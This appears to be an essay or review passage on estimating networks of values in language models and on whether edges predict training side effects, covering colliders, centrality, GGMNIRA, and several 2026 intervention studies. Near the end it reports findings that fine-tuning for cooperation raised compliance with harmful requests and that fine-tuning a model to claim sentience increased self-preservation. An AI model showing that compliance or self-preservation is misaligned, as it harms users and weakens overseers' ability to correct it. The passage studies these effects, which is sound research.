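$$w_{ij}=a+b\,s_{ij}+c\,h_{ij}+d_{ij}$$

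The researcher interprets only the departures, $d_{ij}$, which are the parts of the edges that wording and human data don't predict. The coefficient $c$ can be greater than 1, so it allows for some exaggeration, but it can't correct for exaggeration that changes which human edges appear, as in the example with doubled correlations. To allow for that, the researcher could scale up the human correlations and then recalculate $h_{ij}$.

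Suppose that the regression gives $a=-0.05$, $b=0.30$ and $c=0.60$. These are four of the 45 pairs in an invented network of ten values:

| Pair | Similarity | Human edge | Predicted edge | Model's edge | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and transparency | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Transparency and accountability | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Accountability and loyalty | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
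| Honesty and caution | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 |

The strongest edge, between honesty and transparency, is weak evidence about this particular model because the baseline predicts it almost exactly. The missing edge between accountability and loyalty is more interesting, since both the wording and the human data suggest there should be one. With 200 contexts, departures caused by sampling error alone would usually be within about 0.14 of zero, so the first two departures could easily be noise. Larger departures could also be noise, since about two of the 45 would fall outside that range by chance even if no real departures existed.

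Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė have already tested a baseline without a language model. They used a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the distribution of human answers to each question and the correlations between questions. It scored 0.82 on their measure of similarity to human data, compared with 0.81 for the best of the 37 language models and 0.89 for the real answers of the people being simulated. Reproducing the distributions and correlations of human answers was therefore enough to produce data about as human-like as the best language model's.

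The human data must have the same kind of rows as the model's. If each row is a context, the human figures should be people's average scores in each context, not the scores of individual people. Collecting these averages would be expensive, and a cheaper alternative is to have the same model predict how a typical person would respond in each context, then estimate a network from those predictions. That network would describe the model's predictions about people, including its stereotypes, rather than how people actually respond.

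A departure is only a reason to look more closely, because it could come from a bias towards agreeing, the wording of the prompts or the system that scores the answers. Embeddings can also miss a shared meaning that would be obvious to a reader.

The opposite mistake may be more serious. Suppose a model has learned a real link between accountability and loyalty from human writing, so that contexts which bring out one also bring out the other in its behaviour. If the link is as strong as it is in people, its departure from the baseline will be zero, and the researcher will ignore a real feature of the model. This could happen often, because models learn mainly from human writing. The network alone can't show whether an edge that matches the baseline reflects the model's own judgments or its knowledge of people.

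In some cases, a model's own values and traits may not be clearly separate from what it knows about people. A model might decide what to do by drawing on what it has learned about how an honest and careful person would act. Its knowledge of people would then be part of how its own judgments are organised, and subtracting the human pattern would remove some of the structure the researcher wants to find.

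Researchers could recover some of these edges by testing the model's behaviour. They could give it realistic requests that never mention accountability or loyalty, and have a different person score the responses for each value, so that one scorer's assumptions can't link them. If accountability and loyalty still rise and fall together with the other values held constant, transparent questionnaire wording can't explain the link, and the edge deserves attention even though it resembles one found in people.

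## Does an edge mean that changing one value would change another?

Suppose the edge between honesty and transparency reappears in new contexts and with new wording, holds in the model's behaviour as well as its self-reports, and isn't explained by any response style. A developer who plans to train the model for honesty still can't tell from the edge whether transparency will change too.

### Why an edge has no direction

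The partial correlation of honesty with transparency is the same number as that of transparency with honesty, so it can't show which affects the other. The invented correlations between honesty, transparency and accountability fit all three arrangements below, but training would have different effects in each (in standard deviations):

| What affects what | Raising honesty by 1 | Raising transparency by 1 |
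|---|---|---|
| Honesty → transparency → accountability | Transparency +0.70, accountability +0.42 | Accountability +0.60 |
| Accountability → transparency → honesty | No effect on the other two | Honesty +0.70 |
| Transparency → both honesty and accountability | No effect on the other two | Honesty +0.70, accountability +0.60 |

A missing edge also doesn't guarantee that changing one value will leave the other unchanged. In the first row, honesty and accountability have no edge between them, yet training for honesty raises accountability by 0.42 because the effect passes through transparency.

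Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, use storks to illustrate the same problem. The number of storks correlates with the number of babies, and the correlation disappears when we hold economic development constant. The data alone are consistent with a causal chain in which babies affect the economy and the economy affects storks. We reject that chain because we know something about storks and babies. Nobody has comparable knowledge about honesty and transparency in a language model.

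### A false trade-off

Sometimes there is an edge even though neither value affects the other. Suppose the helpfulness and caution of a model's answers are independent, and a grader also gives each answer an overall quality score. The quality score is the sum of helpfulness, caution and random noise, each with a variance of 1. Quality then has a variance of 3 and correlates at 1/√3, or 0.58, with both helpfulness and caution. With $H$ for helpfulness, $C$ for caution and $Q$ for quality, the partial correlation is:

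$$r_{HC\cdot Q}=\frac{0-\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt3}}{\sqrt{\left(1-\frac13\right)\left(1-\frac13\right)}}=\frac{-1/3}{2/3}=-0.5$$

Helpfulness and caution both raise an answer's quality score, so if two answers have the same score and one is more helpful, the other is probably more cautious. Holding quality constant therefore creates a negative relation between helpfulness and caution. Statisticians call a shared effect like quality a collider.

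Training the model to be more helpful would leave its caution unchanged, although a developer who saw this edge might expect the model to become less cautious. The plain correlation of zero is the better guide here, whereas in the three-value example the partial correlation correctly removed an indirect link. To know which correlation to trust, the developer would already need to know which variables affect which others.

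Leaving overall quality, user satisfaction and other summary scores out of the network helps, but some colliders are harder to spot. For example, a grader may base a trustworthiness score largely on how honest and cautious the answer seems, even though trustworthiness looks like just another value.

### Are central values the best targets?

Clinical researchers have often suggested treating the most central symptom in a network, in the hope that the others will improve with it. By the same reasoning, a developer might train a model on its most central value. In the example above, that would be quality, whose edges to helpfulness and caution are both 0.71, so it has a strength of 1.41, compared with 1.21 for each of the other two. But quality affects neither helpfulness nor caution. If the grader became more generous, the scores would rise and the model's answers would stay the same.

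Dablander and Hinne tested how often centrality misleads in this way. In 500 repetitions per condition, they generated a random causal network, simulated data from it, estimated an undirected network with the graphical lasso, and compared the nodes' centrality with their true causal influence. Strength, closeness, betweenness and the number of edges were only weakly correlated with influence. In a typical case with ten nodes and 1,000 rows, betweenness had a rank correlation of 0.32 with influence.

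Eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to connections with well-connected nodes, did better, but it would still rank quality first in the example. The results may not apply to networks with feedback loops, which network theorists consider important in mental disorders, because the simulated networks had none.

Another objection is that centrality measures were designed for social networks, where information can pass from person to person and someone on many short paths may well be influential (Bringmann, Elmer and colleagues, 2019, *What do centrality measures measure in psychological networks?*). It is unclear what would travel along the shortest path between two symptoms. Centrality also treats nodes as interchangeable, which honesty and brevity are not. *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks* makes the same point about insomnia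 and suicidality, which are both symptoms of depression but hardly have the same clinical meaning.

*Does centrality in a cross-sectional network suggest intervention targets* (Rodebaugh, Tonge and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence from patients with social anxiety disorder. According to Bringmann and colleagues, a symptom's number of edges helped somewhat in predicting whether it mattered, but its closeness and betweenness did not. The best predictor was how many patients reported the symptom. Bringmann and colleagues suggest designing new measures for psychological networks, using measures of importance from the underlying statistical models, or abandoning centrality.

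It is reasonable to use a network only to generate hypotheses and to test them with experiments, especially for language models, where experiments are fairly easy to run. But hypotheses based on central nodes should then be better than those from a simpler rule, such as starting with the value the model violates most often.

### Simulated interventions

Some researchers try to find the best target by simulating an intervention on the estimated network. Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *GGMNIRA as a Gaussian Graphical Model Extension of the NodeIdentifyR Algorithm*, present a version for partial correlation networks. GGMNIRA adds a constant, $\delta$, to the expected level of one node given the others, then calculates how far the average of every node moves. If $\kappa_{ii}$ is node $i$'s diagonal entry in the precision matrix and $r_{ij}$ is its correlation with node $j$, the shifts are:

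$$\text{shift in } i=\delta\,\kappa_{ii},\qquad \text{shift in } j=\delta\,\kappa_{ii}\,r_{ij}$$

In the three-value example, setting $\delta$ to 1 for honesty raises honesty by 1.96, transparency by 1.37 and accountability by 0.82. Dividing by the shift in honesty gives 0.70 for transparency and 0.42 for accountability, which are the original correlations. Likewise, in any network of standardised scores, the projected side effect on another node per unit of change in the target equals the correlation between the two nodes that the fitted network implies.

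These projections are right only if honesty comes first in the chain. In the other two arrangements, raising honesty changes nothing else. The simulation assumes that changes pass along every edge in both directions, so it can't test whether they do.

GGMNIRA then ranks the nodes by how much the whole distribution moves, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the other nodes account for a share $R_i^2$ of node $i$'s variance, the result is:

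$$D_{KL}=\frac{\delta^2}{2\,(1-R_i^2)^2}$$

A node's rank therefore depends only on how well the other nodes predict it. In the collider example, with $\delta$ at 1, quality scores 4.5 while helpfulness and caution score 2, so the simulation ranks quality first, even though it is the only node that doesn't affect another.

Wu and colleagues derive the link to predictability themselves and describe the results as expectations from a model that need real-world testing. They suggest simulation is useful for forming hypotheses about things researchers can't manipulate, such as childhood adversity. This reason is weaker for language models, which are easier to manipulate.

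The results can also depend heavily on the version of the algorithm. Wu and colleagues analysed 745 people's answers to eight questions about discomfort with resting. GGMNIRA ranked one question last, but an older version for yes-or-no data, which required recoding every answer below 5 as 0, ranked it first.

### Kang and colleagues' causal value graphs

Researchers can copy a language model, change the copy, and ask both models the same questions. They can repeat this for hundreds of different changes. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Yipeng Kang and colleagues used such changes to estimate a network of values and to test its predictions. They studied two small models that are now well out of date, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT.

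The network had 17 values, including achievement, empathy, resilience and social cynicism, each measured by more than 20 questions. An answer scored +1 if it supported the value, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if the model was unsure. Each value's score was the average over its questions.

Kang and colleagues changed the answers in two ways. The first was a role prompt giving a name, gender, job and personality type. The second used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activations into features, many with a recognisable meaning. They chose the 25 features most active on the words "your values" in the prompt and amplified one at a time by a factor of 100. Combining 100 roles and an empty role with the 25 features gave 2,525 rows of data.

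They then applied the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It first connects every pair of values, then removes an edge if the two values are independent when some set of other values is held constant. The set can be empty, so the algorithm would correctly find no edge between helpfulness and caution in the collider example. Because the two become related only when quality is held constant, it would also draw arrows from both to quality. In the three-value chain, it could find the two edges but not their direction. The algorithm assumes no feedback loops and no hidden common causes.

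Kang and colleagues tested the graph on 25 roles and questions that they had not used to build it. Whenever a value's score differed from its baseline, they checked which other scores also differed. If the graph is right, the value's successors, those reachable from it by following the arrows, should change more often than the rest. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to draw a graph based on Schwartz's theory.

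| Model and method | Predicted successors that changed | Other values that changed | Successors in GPT-4o's graph | Other values in GPT-4o's graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, internal features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, role prompts | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, internal features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The estimated graphs beat chance by 6 to 28 percentage points in all four cases, and this result is more convincing because the tests used new roles and questions. Graphs that Gemma and Llama drew of their own values did no better than GPT-4o's.

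Still, this is weak evidence that the arrows represent causal effects. Any difference from the baseline counted as a change, whatever its size or direction. If the graph implied that empathy raises understanding, the prediction would count as correct even if understanding fell.

The test also doesn't allow for some values changing more easily than others. Suppose resilience changed in 80% of cases and religious values in 30%, regardless of what happened to other values. A graph whose arrows mostly led to resilience would then score well without any causal links. To rule this out, Kang and colleagues could have compared how often a successor changed when the first value did and did not change. GPT-4o's graph is a weak baseline, because its successors changed less often than the other values in every case. A graph based on plain correlations would have been a better one.

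Most importantly, the interventions rarely changed just one value. Role prompts moved an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while interventions on internal features moved 4.3 and 4.2. (These averages are hard to reconcile with the percentages in the table, so the paper may define "moved" differently in the two places.) Researchers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it acts directly on several variables. If a prompt makes the model play a kind nurse, the role may raise both empathy and understanding, even if neither affects the other. The role is then a hidden common cause, and the PC algorithm assumes there are none.

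Kang and colleagues recognise that both methods can directly affect several values, and they recommend internal features as the more precise option. The features gave the clearest result for Llama but the weakest for Gemma.

### What else changes when a model is trained for one value?

Three studies from 2026 measured side effects without first estimating a partial correlation network. They show what such a network would have to predict.

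In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to instil 15 values, one at a time, in eight open models. They trained each model to prefer a response that expressed the value over one that didn't. They also tested prompting for the value, both alone and combined with the training. Another language model then labelled the values in each model's responses to 6,360 requests about political issues.

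Related values often appeared together. Models trained and prompted for creativity also expressed innovation, and justice appeared with fairness. These pairs are near-synonyms, so the labels may be redundant. Arora and colleagues' lists of the most common values also include some that the models express all the time. When the researchers tried to instil violence in the models that already had some chat training, the most common values were respect, understanding, inclusivity, justice and empathy.

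The comparisons with the original models are more informative. Empathy, honesty and legality increased refusals of harmful requests, while violence and deception reduced them. Creativity reduced them even more than violence or deception, which a developer might not have expected. All 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and validating towards the user.

These effects probably come more from the prompts than from the training. In the three fully instruction-tuned models, training alone raised the share of responses expressing the intended value only from about 3% to about 4%, while a prompt alone raised it to between 16% and 54%.

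Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, come closest to the experiment needed to test a network's edges. They studied 24 traits, such as honesty-humility, power-seeking and caring about the user, in Qwen3.5-9B and its base model, and in Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised one trait at a time with up to four methods: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. Then they measured all the other traits. The changes in those traits, which they call spillover, were typically about a quarter as large as the change in the intended trait.

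Some of the spillover was worrying. In all three models, fine-tuning for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience increased self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues then compared several ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning:

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation with the actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
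| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| The average change when fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The last row is a problem for undirected networks. An edge gives the same prediction for the effect of cooperation on punitiveness as for the effect of punitiveness on cooperation, but in fine-tuning the two directions had little in common. This limits how accurate any symmetrical prediction can be. If the two directions correlate at 0.18 and vary equally, the best possible symmetrical prediction is their average, which correlates with the actual effects at:

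$$\sqrt{\frac{1+0.18}{2}}\approx0.77$$

So an undirected network could still be useful, though never fully accurate. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding limit is about 0.88, because the two directions correlated at 0.56. Both limits are approximate, partly because these are rank correlations and each run was done only once.

One reason for the asymmetry is that some traits shifted regardless of what the training was for, which Hunter and colleagues call drift. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, tended to claim sentience more and care about the user less. Overall, it drifted towards its base model, as if fine-tuning had undone some of its earlier training. Drift alone was as good a predictor of spillover as a system prompt was. A network could therefore seem to predict side effects merely by giving high centrality to traits that shift easily.

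The results of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning agreed only weakly, so the effect of raising honesty on caution may depend on how the developer raises honesty. The example answers used for fine-tuning may also have expressed several traits at once. For instance, training a model on a polite, modest example of cooperation also trains it to be polite and modest. Hunter and colleagues say that they can't cleanly separate effects of the training data from properties of the model.

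Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, study the side effects of steering on Schwartz's ten values. They had four models rate actions in everyday scenarios before and after steering. They steered all four with examples in the prompt, and also steered Qwen3-4B with additional training. For each scenario they calculated how far each value had shifted, then correlated the shifts across scenarios. A positive correlation between security and tradition would mean that in the scenarios where steering raised security most, it also tended to raise tradition most.

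Chen and Shen's overall measure of this co-movement ranged from about 0.09 to 0.16. But the formula as they write it could never give a score below 1, because it includes each value's perfect correlation with itself. If those self-correlations are left out, the scores correspond to a typical correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05 between different values.

The measure also hardly depended on how well the steering worked. When the target was hedonism, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite moved by 0.65 to 0.83 points and had a co-movement score of 0.12 or 0.13. GPT-4o-mini moved by only 0.02 to 0.06 points, but its score was 0.13 or 0.14. If changes in hedonism caused the other changes, we would expect much more co-movement in Gemini. Chen and Shen find that the most strongly coupled values are often conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours in Schwartz's circle. This fits his theory, but a prompt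 that affected all three directly would produce the same result.

### Shared parts inside the model

Side effects could also arise because two values rely on the same parts of a model. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts each value relies on among the attention heads, which let a model use information from earlier in the text. They trained a simple classifier on each head's activity to tell, for example, honest answers from dishonest ones. They labeled the heads whose activity best separated the answers as honesty heads, and used the same procedure to find heads for harmlessness, helpfulness and three features of style.

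They then masked the top 15% of heads for each value, reducing their output to almost zero. In Llama3.1-8B, masking the honesty heads cut the share of honest answers from 61% to 14%, while masking the same number of random heads cut it to 41%. Masking the heads for harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty also affected the other two values, because many heads were in the top 15% for more than one value.

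Masking heads changes the model itself, so it is better evidence of a connection than a correlation between answers. But masking 15% of them is crude, as the damage from random masking shows. The model may also become both less honest and less helpful because it has lost a general ability that honesty and helpfulness require.

Even if the shared heads are specific to values, they are a common cause of honesty and helpfulness, which doesn't mean that one value affects the other. Ma and colleagues also found that the directions of activity for harmlessness and honesty within shared heads were mostly close to perpendicular. A precise change along the honesty direction might therefore leave harmlessness unchanged, even though disabling the whole head would harm both. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established causality.

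### How to test a network with interventions

A decisive test would use a network to predict side effects before anyone has measured them. The researcher would score every value of the unmodified model in several hundred varied contexts, then use those scores to estimate the network, calculate plain correlations and fit a factor model. The researcher would then publish the predictions from all three methods.

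Next, the researcher would train several copies of the model for each value, and several more on neutral material, and score them all in new contexts. The neutral copies make it possible to subtract drift. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the average change in value $j$ after training for value $i$, and $\Delta_{0j}$ is its average change after neutral training, then:

$$\text{side effect of } i \text{ on } j=\frac{\Delta_{ij}-\Delta_{0j}}{\Delta_{ii}-\Delta_{0i}}$$

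Dividing by the change in the intended value makes strong and weak training comparable. Like Hunter and colleagues, the researcher should exclude any value that the training did not change, because dividing by a number close to zero would give meaningless results.

The methods can make quite different predictions from the same data. In the three-value example, these are the predicted changes for each unit of increase in honesty:

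| Prediction based on | Transparency | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain correlations | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Network edges | 0.62 | 0 |
| Factor model, if training acts on the shared factor | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| Factor model, if training acts only on honesty | 0 | 0 |

The edge weights are better for predicting which values will change most than for predicting exact amounts. The researcher could therefore rank the side effects by size, see which set of predictions comes closest to that ranking, and check how often each set gets the direction of change right. For the factor model, the researcher has to decide in advance whether the training should act on the shared factor, because otherwise the model could explain almost any result afterwards.

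If edges and plain correlations predict equally well, controlling for the other values has added nothing, and a table of correlations would be simpler. If the edges predict better, they contain useful information about the effects of training. Neither is much use if it predicts worse than drift does, so the researcher should also report how well drift predicts the side effects before drift is subtracted from them.

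A follow-up experiment could test the network's most distinctive prediction. If honesty, transparency and accountability form a chain in that order, honesty should affect accountability only through transparency. The researcher could train a model for honesty on examples chosen to keep transparency constant, then check whether accountability still rises. If it does, the training must be connected to accountability by another route, such as a direct effect or a hidden common cause.

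The independent unit in this test is the value the researcher trains for. Twenty values give 380 possible side effects but only 20 training targets, and a badly chosen set of training examples could distort all 19 side effects of one target. Using two different sets of examples for each value would help. The researcher should also repeat the test with another training method, since a network might predict the effects of prompts but not of reinforcement learning.

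No published study seems to have done this test as of December 2026. Hunter and colleagues have released their data, which would allow a rough first attempt. They fitted a factor model to 19 of the traits, treating each altered copy of a model as a row, and found three factors that were similar in all three models. Someone could estimate a network from the same rows, leaving out every run that targeted a particular trait, and then use the network to predict the side effects of those runs. But each model has only 73 to 89 rows for 171 possible edges, so only the strongest edges would be reliable enough to test.
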